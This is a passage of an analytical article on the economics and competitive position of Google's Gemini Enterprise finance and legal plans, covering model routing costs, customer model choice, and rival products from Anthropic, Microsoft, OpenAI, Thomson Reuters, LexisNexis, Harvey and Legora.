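These savings are large in percentage terms but small compared with the cost of a lawyer's time. Flash saves about 24 cents per contract, which pays for just over four seconds of work by a lawyer who costs the department $200 an hour. If Flash's draft takes her even five seconds longer to fix, the cheaper model costs more overall. The extra time could easily be much longer, since Flash completed fewer than half as many legal tasks as Argon in the tests described earlier.

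Routing makes more sense when nobody reads each result. A model sorting a million emails by topic might read 1,000 tokens and write 50 per email. Argon would cost $5,000 for the whole job and Flash-Lite $425. If Flash-Lite sorts nearly as well, there is little reason to pay for Argon.

It is hard to tell in advance which work is routine. A two-page NDA looks simple but might contain a clause that stops the client from ever working with the other side's competitors. In Google Cloud's *Meet Gemini*, Google says its routing considers speed, cost and accuracy, but doesn't explain how it predicts accuracy before the work is done.

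The savings may not go to the customer either. A seat's allowance is measured in questions, not tokens, so a firm within its allowance pays the same whether Flash or Argon answers. When Google picks Flash, it saves money and the firm gets the weaker answer. Pay-as-you-go customers do get the saving, so the case for automatic routing is stronger for them.

Google also claims that owning the whole stack, from chips to software, spares customers the "token markups" of rented infrastructure. Its costs may well be lower than those of a company that rents computers, but it doesn't have to pass the savings on to customers. Argon's price doubled on 1 December, when a half-price promotion ended.

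### Can customers override the routing?

Administrators of the Gemini Enterprise app can turn on a menu that lets users choose a model, and can control which models appear in it, according to Google Cloud's *Manage web app features*. If Argon is in the menu, a lawyer can select it for an important contract. Administrators can also add Anthropic's Claude models, which Google Cloud bills by use even if the customer pays for seats.

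Google doesn't describe a similar control for the Financial Research agent, and a bank that calls the agent from its own onboarding software would have no menu for choosing a model. It is also unclear whether a user's choice of model applies to every step of a long task or only to the main answer. A customer that tests either plan should therefore ask which model produced each result.

### What rivals have released

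Google was late to both markets. Several competitors had finished products on sale before it had a preview:

| Company | Product | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for Financial Services | July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Legal | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Legal agent for Word | Generally available from mid-August 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters | Thomson, a model for its CoCounsel Legal product | Announced 24 August 2026 |
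| LexisNexis | Legal Intelligence Engine | Announced 24 August 2026 |
| Google | The finance and legal plans | Preview from 25 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Astra for Law 6.2, a legal model | In independent test rankings by December 2026 |

Prices are hard to compare because specialist legal suppliers generally negotiate with each firm, and the general AI companies tend to include industry features in wider subscriptions. Google's $30 seat also isn't the full price of either plan, so comparing it with the price of a rival's complete product would make Google look cheaper than it is.

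### Anthropic and the February sell-off

Anthropic's finance product is the closest rival to Google's finance plan. It launched in July 2025 with connectors to FactSet, S&P Global, PitchBook and Daloopa, and Anthropic added LSEG and Moody's that October. Claude customers could therefore reach at least six of Google's 13 data sources ten months before the finance plan existed. The October update also included an Excel add-in and skills for work such as valuing a company from its expected cash flows.

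Unlike Google, Anthropic has named customers with results. Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that Claude had raised its productivity by about 20%, or 213,000 hours a year. The fund has around 700 employees, so the hours figure appears to have been calculated as 20% of all staff time, not counted from actual hours saved. Even so, the estimate is more evidence than any of Google's launch customers has published.

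Anthropic's first product for legal work was a small plugin for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, released at the end of January 2026. The plugin was mostly written instructions, much like Google's skills, for jobs such as reviewing contracts and sorting incoming NDAs. Any paying Claude customer could install it, and subscriptions started at about $20 a month.

On 3 February, Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, each lost roughly 15% of their market value. Shares in LSEG, which sells financial data, also fell sharply. Investors seem to have feared that AI companies would start competing with legal and data businesses as well as supplying them with models.

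The sell-off is weak evidence about the plugin, which most of those investors had probably never used. The plugin contained no case law, so a lawyer with a research question still needed a legal database. But the investors' fear was reasonable, because if lawyers do most of their work in a general assistant, its owner gains bargaining power over the companies that supply its information.

Anthropic followed with Claude for Legal in May. It also offers Claude inside Microsoft Word, where contract review is the leading use. Claude has a public HighQ connector, which Gemini still lacks.

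Google competes with Anthropic but is also one of its major investors. Google has sold Claude in its own app since October, so a law firm could use Google's legal plan with Anthropic's model, and Google would still make money.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already write in Word. TechRadar reports that its legal agent for Word entered public preview in mid-June and became generally available in mid-August, so firms could buy a finished product before Google announced its preview. The agent probably requires Microsoft 365 Copilot, which cost businesses $30 a user a month on top of their Office subscription when it launched in 2023.

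The agent seems narrower than Google's legal plan. It works on the document the lawyer has open, while Google also wants to connect the document system, the evidence platform and the court database. The narrower tool may be enough for a lawyer who mostly negotiates contracts. Gemini works in Microsoft 365, so a firm can use it without giving up Word.

It was less clear in August whether OpenAI had a legal product. TechRadar found that it had ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, and a web page for financial customers, but no packaged legal edition. Artificial Lawyer's *Google Launches Gemini Enterprise for Legal* counted OpenAI among the companies with a dedicated legal product, but described that product as still rolling out. In June, OpenAI had hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to build legal products.

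By December OpenAI had at least a specialised model, Astra for Law 6.2, which led the Artificial Analysis test of legal work. A model alone doesn't give a firm ethical walls or links to its files, so a firm choosing between OpenAI and Google would also need to compare what each offers for those.

### Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis

The established legal publishers made announcements the day before Google's launch. Thomson Reuters introduced Thomson, its first proprietary large language model. ComplexDiscovery reports that the company spent $40 million training it on decades of material from Westlaw, its news service and its other legal and tax products.

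Thomson's first use is in Tabular Analysis, a feature of CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI product for lawyers. Thomson Reuters will use its own model where that helps most and other companies' models elsewhere. This is also a form of routing, but it takes into account whether a model is specialized or general as well as its price.

LexisNexis announced the Legal Intelligence Engine, which rebuilds its AI assistant, Protégé, around an orchestration layer, software that divides a request into steps and assigns each one to an agent or tool. For a research question, it might use one agent to find cases, another to check whether later courts had overruled them and a third to draft the answer.

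Google's legal plan doesn't include Westlaw's or LexisNexis's library of case law, or either publisher's citator. After February, the publishers might understandably keep their most valuable product out of another company's assistant.

A litigation firm needs Westlaw or something like it, and would probably keep paying for it after buying Google's plan. A legal department can compare supplier contracts with a playbook without such a service.

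### Harvey and Legora, both partners and rivals

Harvey and Legora compete with Google's skills in research, drafting and contract review, but both also supply connectors to the legal plan.

Legora's arrangement shows how a supplier can offer its tools in Gemini without giving up its own business. Only approved customers of both companies can use the connector, and they get only "some" of Legora's capabilities in Gemini. Each answer links back to Legora, where the lawyer can check the sources and continue the work. Legora's chief product officer said that "deeper legal work" would stay in Legora.

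The connector helps Legora keep customers who want to start every task in one place, but it could also reduce the number of seats Legora sells. If a firm pays for 500 Legora seats and finds that most of its lawyers only ask Legora simple questions through Gemini, it might use Google's own skills for those questions and renew only 100 seats.

Google takes a risk by letting lawyers reach Harvey through Gemini. If they open Gemini mainly for that, a law firm has little reason to pay extra for Google's own legal skills. But The Next Web argues that Google has no better option, because law firms have already bought specialist tools and won't give them up. Legora, one of the specialists, reached $100 million in revenue in 18 months.

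Artificial Lawyer thinks Google accepts that it can't yet do everything legal work needs and that it needs allies "for now". The obvious next step would be for Google to build the deeper features itself. Legora would have more to fear from that than Harvey, which has some protection because Google's parent company holds a stake in it through its venture arm, GV.

A firm that wants to use Harvey or Legora through Gemini has to pay Google as well as Harvey or Legora. That may be worthwhile if it saves lawyers from wondering which tool to open, but a firm that is happy working directly in Harvey would be paying Google mainly for convenience.

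### The argument over industry packages

Kurian argues that a capable model isn't enough on its own. Google also says that customers who assemble separate products themselves face a "steep integration tax", according to ITWeb's *Google takes Gemini AI into finance, legal sectors*. On this view, an industry package is worth buying because its skills, data links and controls already work together.

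Futurum Group largely agrees. It thinks regulated buyers worry that the system around a model will leak confidential information or breach an ethical wall, and have rarely doubted that the model can draft a contract summary. On this view, "the model was never going to be the application," so Google could succeed without the best one.

Futurum sees a gap that Google's controls could fill. In its own June survey, only 45.1% of organizations had audit logs for their AI agents, and 75% had suffered an incident in the past year that AI contributed to.

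The survey doesn't show that logs would prevent incidents. In the survey, 45.1% of organizations had logs and 75% had an incident, so at least 20.1% had both (45.1% + 75% − 100%), or at least about 45% of those with logs. Logs mostly help people find out what went wrong. The survey was about software engineering, not banking or law, and Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies.

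Other analysts are more doubtful and think industry packages are still unproven, according to LeMagIT's *Google Cloud décline Gemini Enterprise pour les services financiers et légaux* (2026). Futurum itself says that without the industry-specific connectors, Google's two plans are largely the same product. It also leaves open whether a bank or law firm will trust a general supplier's controls more than a specialist's deeper knowledge.

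Connectors are unlikely to set Google apart for long, because suppliers want their services to work with competing products too. On the day of Google's launch, the evidence platform Everlaw also announced links with Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Microsoft. Skills are mostly written instructions, which competitors can write too.

The gap between Argon and Flash in the legal test suggests that the model also matters more than Futurum thinks. Thomson Reuters evidently thinks a specialised model is worth $40 million. OpenAI has built one for law, though its high score doesn't show how much specialising helped. Google has announced no specialised model for either plan.

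Separating the problem of access from the problem of quality resolves much of the disagreement. A firm needs permissions and logs it trusts before it can let any model read client files, however good the model is. Once it has those, the quality of the work depends largely on the model, the data and the instructions. Google's case is strongest on access, but most of the access controls come with the general platform, so they aren't a reason to pay more for a package.

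The packages also suit finance better than law. Futurum points out that financial research follows similar methods at different banks, while legal work depends on each firm's playbooks and its partners' judgment. A bank might use many of Google's 50 skills as they are, but a law firm would have to rewrite more of them and so would gain less from buying them ready-made.

A firm that already uses Gemini has the best reason to try a plan, since it has approved the supplier and trained its staff. According to The Next Web, this kind of advantage often matters more than product quality in business software. A firm satisfied with Claude or Microsoft would need evidence that Google's package does the work better, and nobody has published any.

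Such a firm could run the comparison itself by having Gemini review 50 old contracts on the ordinary platform, then again with the legal plan's skills, using the same connectors both times. Suppose the skills produced ten more reviews that needed no correction, and each saved a lawyer half an hour. At $200 an hour, that would be worth $1,000. If a team of 20 lawyers handles 50 contracts a month, the legal plan would be worth up to $50 per lawyer a month for this work, on top of the price of the Gemini seat.
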